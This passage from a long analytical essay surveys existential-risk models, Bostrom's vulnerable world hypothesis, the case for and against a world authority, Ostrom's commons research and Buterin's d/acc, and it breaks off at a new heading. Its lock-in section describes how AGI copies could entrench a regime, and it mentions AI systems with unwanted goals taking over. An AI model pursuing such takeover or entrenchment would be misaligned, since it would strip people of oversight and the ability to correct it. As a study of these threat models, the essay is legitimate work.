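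State risk and transition risk can also pull in opposite directions. In the first example, total state risk at today's speed was 0.4. Let s be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, and suppose that total transition risk is 0.1 at that speed and that ζ is 2. Then

X = 0.4/s + 0.1s

X is lowest when s is 2, so society should go at twice today's speed. If transition risk at today's speed were 1.6 instead of 0.1, society should go at half today's speed. It should never stop completely, because 0.4/s grows without limit as s approaches zero. The December 2025 text, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), likewise concludes that the safest growth rate may be limited but is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

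That conclusion depends on adding up risk over an unlimited future. Suppose today's state risk is 0.01% a year and developing all the technology still to come has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. A society that stops now has about a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years, and that chance takes about 6,900 years to reach 50%. On these figures, stopping gives civilisation a better chance of lasting a thousand years. If state risk were 0.1% a year, stopping would become the worse choice after about 690 years. The argument against stasis is therefore much weaker over a thousand years than over all time, unless state risk is already high.

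Whether a temporary pause helps depends on how the time is used. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that is developing powerful AI. In the model, delay alone makes things worse, because it adds state risk without reducing transition risk, but delay helps if the laboratory uses the time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It can fall to 8% if the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models at the original pace, with spare computing power still going to safety. The laboratory then reaches every milestone late by the same amount, at most a year. These figures are based on a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

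### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires the hazard rate to fall a long way, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect this. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) replies to people who believe both that the risk this century is very high, perhaps 20%, and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, civilisation can expect to survive only four more on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. But if the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, removing the present 20% adds about 2,000 centuries. So the two beliefs are compatible only if the present is a time of perils, a period of high risk that will be followed by much lower risk.

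One popular argument is that humanity's wisdom will eventually catch up with its power. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of a later paper by Thorstad, nobody has stated this argument precisely, and Thorstad's own two attempts did not produce a convincing case.

Thorstad also examined Aschenbrenner's original Kuznets curve, a model in which the hazard rate rises with total consumption and falls as society produces more safety. He objected that consumption is the wrong cause. It drives climate change, but people who are pessimistic about this century mostly fear engineered pandemics and AI, which come from new technology.

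Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism. It makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, which addresses the complaint about causes. But the hazard rate still falls only because they assume that β is greater than α. If it is not, by their own account catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* criticised the 2020 model on similar grounds, because the chance of survival in that model depended on two constants for which there was little evidence.

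Even if the assumption is right, the danger lasts a long time. At the simulation's long-run rate of decline, the hazard rate takes almost 600 years to fall by 90%. People who think reducing risk now has enormous value usually expect the danger to pass much sooner.

The one rough estimate of β starts from a judgement by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Giving up about 0.06% of world consumption would therefore lower the risk by more than 5%, from which Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β is at least 86 at present. If that is even roughly right, safety is very cheap. Governments still have not paid for it, though a planner who behaved as the model assumes would have done so already.

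### How much risk a planner would accept

Economists have also asked how much danger is worth accepting for growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares futures with very advanced AI, from one in which it serves human welfare to others in which it takes over and pursues its own goals. They conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, and that the world spends too little on it. According to *AI acceleration*, published by Faster, Please!, Jones found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He made an exception for AI that could help people live much longer, because longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

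Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own assumptions about well-being lead to similar caution. Suppose a year of life is worth four times what a person consumes in a year, consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. If there are no other risks, these are the largest one-off chances of extinction that the planner would accept:

| γ | To double growth to 4% a year | For unlimited consumption at once |
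|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 22% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4% |

The faster extra consumption loses its value, the less risk is worth taking to get it. The simulated society has a chance of lasting for ever only if γ is above 1, so anyone who relies on the model's hopeful result should be unwilling to gamble much for growth alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that societies in standard economic models put more weight on safety as they grow richer, and treats this as a reason to favour safety over faster growth, other things being equal.

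In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. A government that speeds up technology but refuses to restrict its use would lose most of that benefit.

### Manheim's case against both sides

David Manheim, who warned that technical progress could make civilisation fragile, also rejects the idea that standing still is safe. In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, Manheim takes up the writer Lewis Anslow's point that society keeps changing even when technology is held still. Where campaigners against nuclear power succeeded, people went on wanting more electricity, so power companies burned more coal, which the campaigners had not intended. Similarly, if AI research halted today, companies could still find new uses for their existing systems, which would go on automating jobs.

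Manheim calls the choice a trade-off between two sets of risks rather than concluding that faster is better, and he thinks reasonable people can disagree about which set is worse in a given case. Elsewhere he argues that enthusiasts for progress are wrong to treat building houses and power stations as equivalent to racing ahead with AI or synthetic biology. People can usually foresee the effects of more housing, but a radically new technology can change the rules under which they deal with one another, and cooperation depends on rules that last long enough for people to learn them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, he is saying that ζ is well above 1 for some technologies.

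He would speed up useful building and be extremely cautious about a few technologies. The formal models cannot represent this well, because they include only one kind of technology, which speeds up or slows down as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limitation and say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

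### Rival states in place of the planner

The world has no single planner, so suppose instead that ten equal states each choose their own x and count only the lives of their own citizens. Suppose also that the world's hazard rate is the average of the ten rates their choices would produce. Each state then bears the full sacrifice its caution requires but gets only a tenth of the benefit. With the rest of the simulation unchanged, the hazard rate peaks about 80 years later, at about 0.9% a year, and the chance of surviving falls from 65% to roughly 10%. Faster growth would still help, because even selfish states would eventually become rich enough to want more safety.

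Fear of conquest could prevent that. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected to the 2020 model on the grounds that even rich states may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that careful countries may lower their safety standards to keep up with rivals that grow faster by taking shortcuts.

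In the extreme case, no state ever dares to reduce x below 1. With the simulation's figures, the hazard rate then keeps rising by 2% a year from its present 0.1%, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within about 135 years. That would take 84 years if technology grew twice as fast, and about 690 if technology stopped advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when civilisation cannot last for ever, faster growth may shorten its life. States in such a race would all gain centuries by stopping together, but any state that stopped alone would be at the mercy of the others.

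## The case for a world authority over dangerous technology

If every state in a race would gain if all of them stopped, but none dares to stop alone, one remedy is an authority that can make them all stop. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes a 1945 speech in which Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that the world had to abolish war, not just make it rare, or expect to see its cities in ruins. Von Neumann doubted that nations could create such an authority before settling the disputes that made it necessary. Nick Bostrom has since argued that civilisation may not survive without one.

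### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

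Bostrom's main example of luck is that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after losing a few cities, governments might have confiscated all glass and executed people who hid it.

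The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Civilisation could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if the risk of extinction were small.

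The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

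He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type and example | How devastation happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Almost anyone can destroy a city, and a few people want to | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Whichever nuclear power attacks first survives, so each is afraid to wait | Global governance |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Emissions that benefit each polluter warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
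| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment that everyone thought safe destroys the planet | More caution from everyone able to run the experiment |

Only the first type requires anyone to want destruction. The emissions problem has the same logic as the polluted lake with its fish farms. Bostrom suggests that half the world's population might take an action that saved each of them less than 1% of their income, even if the combined effect devastated civilisation.

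### Why weaker measures might fail

Stopping all invention would avoid black balls, but Bostrom considers this unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours *differential technological development*, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, governments could discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make bombs easier to build. This delays the danger but does not remove it if attacking remains easier than defending however far technology advances.

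Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction would also cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One person might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. That range covers almost four factors of ten, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only where the damage would have been less than twice the threshold for devastation. Such cases make up about 8% of the range.

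The police would have to stop almost every attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,300 people today. If 8,300 people each tried to destroy a different city and the police stopped 99% of them, 83 cities would still be lost. Even a 99.99% chance of stopping each attacker would leave a 56% chance that at least one got through, which would be far too high if a single success could start a pandemic that killed billions.

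Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a necklace with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

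Good policing in most countries would not be enough, because a country that refused to watch its citizens could shelter somebody making the pathogen. It might refuse for an admirable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Domestic surveillance also would not stop states from attacking one another. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He therefore concludes that a general ability to withstand black balls requires both extremely effective policing and a global authority that can compel states to cooperate.

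Governments that waited for a clear threat before giving up so much might act too late, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger could explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who wanted to use the system for repression could switch it on.

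He does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and makes no overall judgement about surveillance or global governance. He argues that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this particular reason for them becomes, though other reasons might outweigh it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticised his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, and a commenter replied that he had discussed the dangers himself. The first steps he suggests are modest, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines.

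### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxes and borders. A world government would be a singleton, whether it was a democratic republic or a dictatorship. So would a sufficiently powerful machine, and even a moral code might be one if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A singleton could limit itself to guaranteeing security and let people live as they liked. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, because people have organised themselves on a larger and larger scale, from bands to nation states.

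Bostrom wants to stop competition from eroding what people value, as does Assadi, who lists world government among the three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. In a related paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers a world of digital minds that can copy themselves. Minds that only work can afford more copies than those that spend part of their time on music, humour and friendship. In the extreme case, the most successful minds might not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy a rich and busy civilisation.

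Even a small difference in growth would eventually let pure workers far outnumber minds with other interests. If the two groups started out equal in number, and the pure workers grew by 10% a year while the others grew by 9%, there would be about 9,000 pure workers for every other mind after a thousand years. A tax that lowered the workers' growth by one percentage point would keep the numbers equal. A country that imposed the tax alone would fall behind its rivals, but a singleton would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals.

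### A tyranny without rivals

The lack of rivals is also the main objection to a world authority. When one state becomes oppressive or ruins its economy, some of its people can emigrate, neighbours can intervene, and better-run countries can inspire reform. Bostrom acknowledges that none of these checks would remain if a singleton went bad. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also stresses that people harmed by a world government's policies could not leave. It adds that voters, who already know little about national politics, would know even less about a world government's policies.

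The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether totalitarian rule ended quickly in the twentieth century only by accident. Nazi Germany fell after 12 years because it lost a war, but Soviet and Chinese communism changed mainly because later leaders believed in it less than Stalin and Mao had. In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan argues that such regimes need successors who share the founders' beliefs if they are to last. But as long as freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith. A world government would not face this dilemma, so he calls movement towards one the great political danger.

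According to a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan put at 5% the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower (*Risks of stable totalitarianism*). A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then remove its foreign rivals, suppress resistance at home and prevent social change.

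Five per cent is far below the 63% chance of catastrophe that a hazard rate of 0.1% a year produces over a thousand years. However, Caplan's estimate includes futures in which nobody ever builds a world government, and a decision to build one would presumably raise it. A fairer comparison is between the danger that an authority removes and the danger that it adds. Suppose it cuts the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.01% a year but has its own yearly chance of turning into a permanent tyranny:

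| Yearly chance of permanent tyranny | Chance of avoiding both disasters for 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| No authority | 37% |
| 0.05% | 55% |
| 0.09% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 12% |

On these invented figures, the authority is worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below about 9% per century. Anyone who thinks endless oppression is worse than extinction would set the limit lower. The comparison also assumes that the authority makes catastrophe less likely, but a harsh one might provoke more people into wanting to destroy everything.

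### How a set of goals could last indefinitely

Past tyrannies depended on people who grew old, changed their minds or joined coups. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these weaknesses. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and lock-in as an event after which some feature of the future has far fewer likely outcomes than before.

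The founders of such an institution would begin by storing their goals in one or more digital minds. Unlike a written constitution, these minds could judge new cases that the founders had never considered. The institution would keep copies in many places and compare them regularly, correcting any copy that disagreed with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance per year of corrupting a particular yes-or-no instruction, the chance that most of three copies are wrong at the end of a year is about 0.03%. With 15 copies, the chance of such an error in a million years is below one in a million.

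Other AI systems with the same goals would do all the essential work, including that of soldiers, police and officials. The regime would not need generals, so it could not be overthrown by them. That may matter more than solving the problem of succession, which Caplan emphasises. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only four years. If so, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and a regime would gain less from keeping its ruler alive than from automating its army.

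Even an accurately copied AI system could change its goals as it learned about the world. For important decisions, the institution could therefore start fresh copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agreed. It could often reset the copies that do routine work and have less experienced copies supervise them. If an argument kept changing the systems' judgement, the institution could keep them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy, or all technological and social change.

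Finally, the institution would have to stop other people from building a rival or escaping into space. It might do this by assigning a computer to watch each person. In 2022, a computer roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 a year, roughly seven times the world's output per person at market prices. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, watching each person would cost about $2,400 a year after twenty years.

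Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They are especially confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, since a regime that accepted complete stagnation would have little need to learn anything new. They have weaker evidence that engineers can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. If engineers fail, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unwanted goals to take over, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

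The idea was less well supported before this paper appeared. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the blog's own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and points to informal notes by Riedel. The paper is far more thorough, but its argument is still about machines that nobody has built, and no human institution has lasted long enough to test it.

### Ways to limit the authority

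Defenders of a world authority can reply that it needs much less power than a totalitarian state. Bostrom says his argument supports policing only acts that almost everyone condemns, and global governance only where failure would devastate civilisation. Such an authority could ban engineered pandemics and leave religion, schools and taxes to national governments. But a limited mandate would not limit its capabilities. An organisation that can find every hidden laboratory can also find every dissident, and one strong enough to disarm the great powers may be too strong for them to restrain.

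Dividing the authority's powers offers better protection. Bostrom suggests using encryption so that a surveillance system works only if several independent parties agree. In another version, software sends anonymous footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Requiring more approvals prevents more improper searches but also blocks more proper ones. Five keyholders might each have a 10% chance of approving an improper search and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one. If all five must agree, only one improper search in 100,000 goes ahead, but 41% of the proper ones are blocked. If three votes are enough, each kind of mistake happens less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the five decide independently, so it doesn't hold if one faction appoints them all.

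A sunset clause would end the authority on a fixed date unless its members renewed it, but legislatures tend to renew emergency powers. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act that were due to expire. A world authority could also ignore its deadline if nobody were strong enough to enforce it. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* might help, because AI systems that faithfully preserve goals could preserve a term limit or voters' right to change the rules. The original design would then matter a great deal, because a flaw in it could last as long as the safeguards.

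For some technologies, partial enforcement may be enough. No terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and inspectors can focus on a few hundred facilities. Monitoring the companies that make DNA would work similarly as long as most people had to buy from them. This is the most convincing of the replies, because it requires neither a single world government nor surveillance of most of daily life. But it works only while the inputs stay scarce. A cheap machine that made DNA at home would end that protection, and laser enrichment could weaken the controls on nuclear weapons.

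### How long it would have to last

An authority has to last as long as the vulnerability it controls. Bostrom says a vulnerability ends when people can afford a defence that prevents unacceptable damage, or when civilisation loses the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the vulnerability is permanent. He thinks nuclear weapons may create a permanent vulnerability, since an adequate defence against them may be impossible.

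If the authority fell too soon, states would still know how to build what it had banned, and each would have reason to build it first. The danger might be greater than before. Bostrom suggests that a world authority could keep some nuclear weapons to deter cheats, and whoever seized them during its collapse would have a head start. Collapse is also a concern under Tainter's theory, because a world government in trouble would have no neighbour to take over its territory.

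Waring and colleagues put a generation of states at about 250 years. If a world authority had that average lifespan and a constant yearly chance of ending, these would be its chances of outlasting the danger:

| Time until a defence is ready | Chance that the authority lasts until then |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 82% |
| 300 years | 30% |
| 1,000 years | 2% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a world authority would need an average lifespan of about 9,500 years. Such durability would make it useful but also very hard to remove if it became oppressive. A temporary authority avoids much of this problem, but only if people use the time to develop defences. The case for one is therefore much better for engineered pathogens than for nuclear weapons, because vaccines, air filters and early detection could improve within decades.

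## The case for dispersed power and strong defences

If good defences are developed soon enough, people may be able to do without a world authority. Some writers would rather keep power in many hands, so that one bad decision cannot ruin everyone, and develop technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Kemp's claim that democracies are more resilient gives this view some support.

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that ran their own fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) argues that letting many groups try their own rules makes it much less likely that they all fail, even though no single group becomes less likely to fail. Suppose ten valleys each have a 10% chance of choosing rules that ruin their pasture. The chance of losing every pasture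 is 10% if one ministry chooses for all of them, but one in ten billion if the valleys choose independently.

However, the chance of losing at least one pasture rises from 10% to 65%. Herders are still better off, because nine valleys can help the tenth. Dispersing power makes civilisation safer only if failures stay local in this way. Spreading research across many laboratories would be far more dangerous than keeping it in one if a leak from any of them could start a global pandemic.

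### How the fishers of Alanya share the sea

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will destroy it unless the state or private owners take over. Ostrom and her colleagues reply with a satellite image of grassland in southern Siberia, Mongolia and northern China. Mongolia let its herders keep moving as a group between seasonal pastures, and about a tenth of its grassland had degraded. In the Russian part, where the state had imposed collective farms with permanent settlements, about three quarters had degraded. China had tried collectives and then divided the land among households, and more than a third of its grassland had degraded.

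Ostrom's best-known fishery is at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* reports about 100 fishermen and 45 small boats there in the late 1970s. The number of boats with nets had grown from 1960, and their crews crowded the best places and cut off one another's fish. Over about 15 years, the fishermen worked out the lottery and daily rotation that Assadi cites as an example of coordination. Each September they meet in a coffee house and draw lots for fishing sites, which are far enough apart that the nets don't interfere. The boats move east each day until January, then west when the migrating fish turn back. In 1983 there were 37 boats and 34 sites, so on any day three crews mended nets, rested or fished with lines.

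The fishers leave a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it is not legally binding. They enforce it through social pressure and sometimes threats of violence.

Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, uses game theory to explain why so few people cheat. In one of his examples, two fishers choose between a site worth 14 and a site worth 6. If both go to the better site, they get 7 each. A lottery that fixed their places for the whole season would fail, because the loser would get 6 by obeying and 7 by intruding. If they swap places every day, each averages 10, so both would be worse off if the arrangement broke down. With many boats, a fisher who stays at a good site wrongs a different neighbour each day. That neighbour finds him there when he arrives to fish, so nobody has to pay for inspectors.

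The rules at Alanya settle who fishes where, which is easier than limiting how many fish people take. Other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, did worse. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, they suffered from overfishing and had more fishers, with more varied interests, than Alanya.

### Which conditions fail between states

Communities like Alanya's know who their members are, can watch one another cheaply and expect to meet again next year. States meet these conditions only in part:

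- **Known members.** Governments know which other governments exist, so this condition holds for a treaty on nuclear weapons. It fails for engineered pathogens, because nobody has a list of every person who could make one.
- **Cheap monitoring.** This usually fails. A fisher can see a boat on his site, but the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for years.
- **Repeated contact.** States deal with each other for centuries, so they can punish a cheat later, unless the first cheat can disarm them all. At Alanya nobody can win the whole sea in a day.

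Ostrom and colleagues add that treaties need each government's consent, so some governments hold out for special privileges before they join. They also note that people who ruined a local resource could often move to another, but nobody can leave the planet.

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, nevertheless thinks that much of Ostrom's approach applies to global resources and risky new technologies, with some changes. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more confident, on the grounds that the logic of cooperation is similar at local and global scales. That confidence seems reasonable for ocean fisheries, where damage builds up over years and governments can correct a bad rule, but less so for a weapon that could do its damage in a month.

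### Changing the order of inventions

A country that can protect itself has less need to know what its neighbours are doing. Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, is attractive for this reason. Nobody has to prevent a dangerous invention for ever if a defence against it is developed first.

If a cheap way to engineer pathogens were 20 years away and good defences were 40 years away, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between, the total risk would be about 18%. Developing the defences ten years sooner or delaying the dangerous method by ten years would cut the risk to about 10%, and doing both would eliminate the gap.

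Von Neumann objected that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. This is true of some research, since a biologist who learns why a virus spreads could use the knowledge to make a vaccine or a worse virus. But some technologies, such as air filters, protect people from infection and cannot cause it. The policy can work if governments and donors identify even some of the technologies that clearly favour defence or attack.

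Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that companies pursuing profit will not automatically choose these technologies. A person who buys a good mask, for example, also protects strangers who pay nothing for it. One of his remedies is *quadratic funding*, in which a donor's matching fund favours projects with wide support. In the basic version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, so a hundred gifts of $1 bring in $10,000, while a single gift of $100 brings in $100. Buterin admits that such schemes can become popularity contests and neglect useful work that the public never sees.

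### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that dropping any part of it is dangerous. Without the emphasis on defence, the world faces constant danger, and somebody may offer protection and then stay in power permanently. Without decentralisation, the authorities can cause a disaster, and he suggests that government-funded virus research may have started the Covid pandemic. Without acceleration, whoever secretly keeps developing technology gets ahead.

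Buterin wants people to build biological, cyber, physical and informational defences. He does not rank them, although his most detailed example is about a pandemic. All four are meant to let people protect themselves without first deciding whom to trust with power over everyone. He expects free and decentralised societies to do best where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a period of general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. Better defences would therefore remove much of the reason for a world authority.

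### The offence-defence balance

The *offence-defence balance* compares what it takes to attack with what it takes to stop the attack. It can differ within a single field:

| Field | Favours the attacker | Favours the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | A virus that infected people pass on | Air filters that remove viruses nobody has identified yet |
| Cyber | One overlooked flaw that opens a whole network | Encryption, where one more bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it |
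| Physical | A nuclear missile | Solar panels and batteries spread over thousands of roofs |
| Informational | A false story that takes a minute to write | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when people who usually disagree find them helpful |

Encryption is one of the defender's greatest advantages, but only while no one finds a faster way to break it than guessing the key. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports Buterin's own concern that AI could weaken the systems protecting digital money and private messages. One mathematical discovery could expose everyone who used the same encryption method, however widely dispersed their computers were.

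D/acc works least well against nuclear weapons. Rooftop solar panels may give survivors electricity, but they do not stop missiles. An effective missile shield could frighten other states, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation.

Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour defence in the end. Even if it does, people may have to give up some consumption now to benefit much later. He mentions that the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but only in tens of billions of years.

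### When one attacker may be enough

Unlike a nuclear bomb, which destroys one city, a contagious virus can spread around the world. If each of the 83 attackers who got past the police in the earlier example released such a virus, one success could be enough to cause a pandemic.

Defenders can reply that a release need not become a pandemic. In Buterin's scenario, set in 2042, monitoring of sewage and social media has already stopped two outbreaks early. A third gets further. Pocket air testers receive an update to detect the new virus, and hospitals expect to make a vaccine within weeks from published instructions. Most people do nothing and rely on filtered air. About 60% wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over in two months.

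An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each case would normally infect five. If air filtering cuts transmission by 60%, the number falls to two, and cases still double with every round of infection. Masks and isolation that cut transmission by 60% would have the same effect on their own. If they are added to air filtering and cut the remaining transmission by 60%, the number falls to 0.8, and a hundred initial cases lead to about 500 in all before the virus disappears.

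Unlike preventive policing, which has to cover every country, these defences work even if some countries don't take part. If a neighbour does nothing, travellers will keep bringing the virus in, but each imported case will lead to only four more on average.

Layered defences protect less well if one weakness can defeat several of them. If three layers each fail independently against one release in ten, one release in 1,000 gets through all three, and the 83 releases carry an 8% chance of a pandemic. That chance rises to about 60% if each attacker also has a 1% chance of designing a virus that evades all three layers, perhaps because insects carry it or it spreads for months without symptoms. It falls back to 9% if the police stop 99.9% of attackers instead of 99%. Layered defence therefore makes ordinary policing much more effective, but some policing is still necessary.

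### Where d/acc still needs central control

Buterin himself would keep a little central control over AI. If making people legally liable for harm proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Any one of the three bodies could also halt every machine by withholding its signature. Buterin calls the measure a stopgap because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier.

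In his newest essay, from December 2026, Buterin replies to Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Moloch. He criticises "Plan C", in which a supposedly safe AI company would gain a decisive lead and push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks this could make even safety-minded laboratories distrust one another. He favours wider access to models that anyone can download, and splitting the weights (the numbers a trained model runs on) of others. He also favours cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). The obvious risk of downloadable models is that attackers can use them as easily as defenders can.

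*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the policy would last only if developers kept choosing defensive technologies, and other people kept approving of them for doing so, long after today's supporters have died. This is possible, since religions, markets and democracy have spread from one generation to the next for centuries. But those did not depend on approval alone, and a developer in 2200 may earn more from a dangerous product.

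### Planning for recovery

Recovery planning aims to make the damage temporary if defences fail, but it does not reduce the risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of a global breakdown is 0.1% and half of breakdowns are permanent, the chance of a permanent one within a thousand years is about 39%. If only a tenth are permanent, the chance falls to about 10%, even though breakdowns are just as likely.

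Seed vaults protect the crops that survivors would need. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds duplicate seeds from collections around the world. In 2015, scientists cut off by war from their seed bank near Aleppo withdrew their duplicates. They grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seed back to Svalbard. This worked because the rest of the world was still functioning. After a global breakdown, survivors would also need enough food to last until the first harvest.

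Stored knowledge helps only if people can use it. In the 2000s, American engineers refurbishing nuclear warheads needed a material code-named Fogbank, which the country had made in the 1980s. Their predecessors had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. The engineers took years to relearn it, even with a working industrial economy to support them. Survivors would need an archive with instructions for simple tools as well as advanced ones, and ideally people who still practised the skills.

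Local production would let a region keep going when trade stops. Buterin's vaccines, which hospitals could make with ordinary equipment, would help, as would solar panels and batteries. A panel can work for decades after its factory closes, but a town that cannot make replacements will eventually run out. Local production can also spread dangerous abilities. A small DNA-making machine that helped an isolated hospital produce a vaccine could also help somebody make a virus.

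## Whether history shows that competition drives technology

If Schmookler was right that rivalry forces societies to adopt more powerful tools, the effect should be clearest in weapons. Armies and walls have also left plenty of evidence, both in the ground and in written records.

### What came before new weapons

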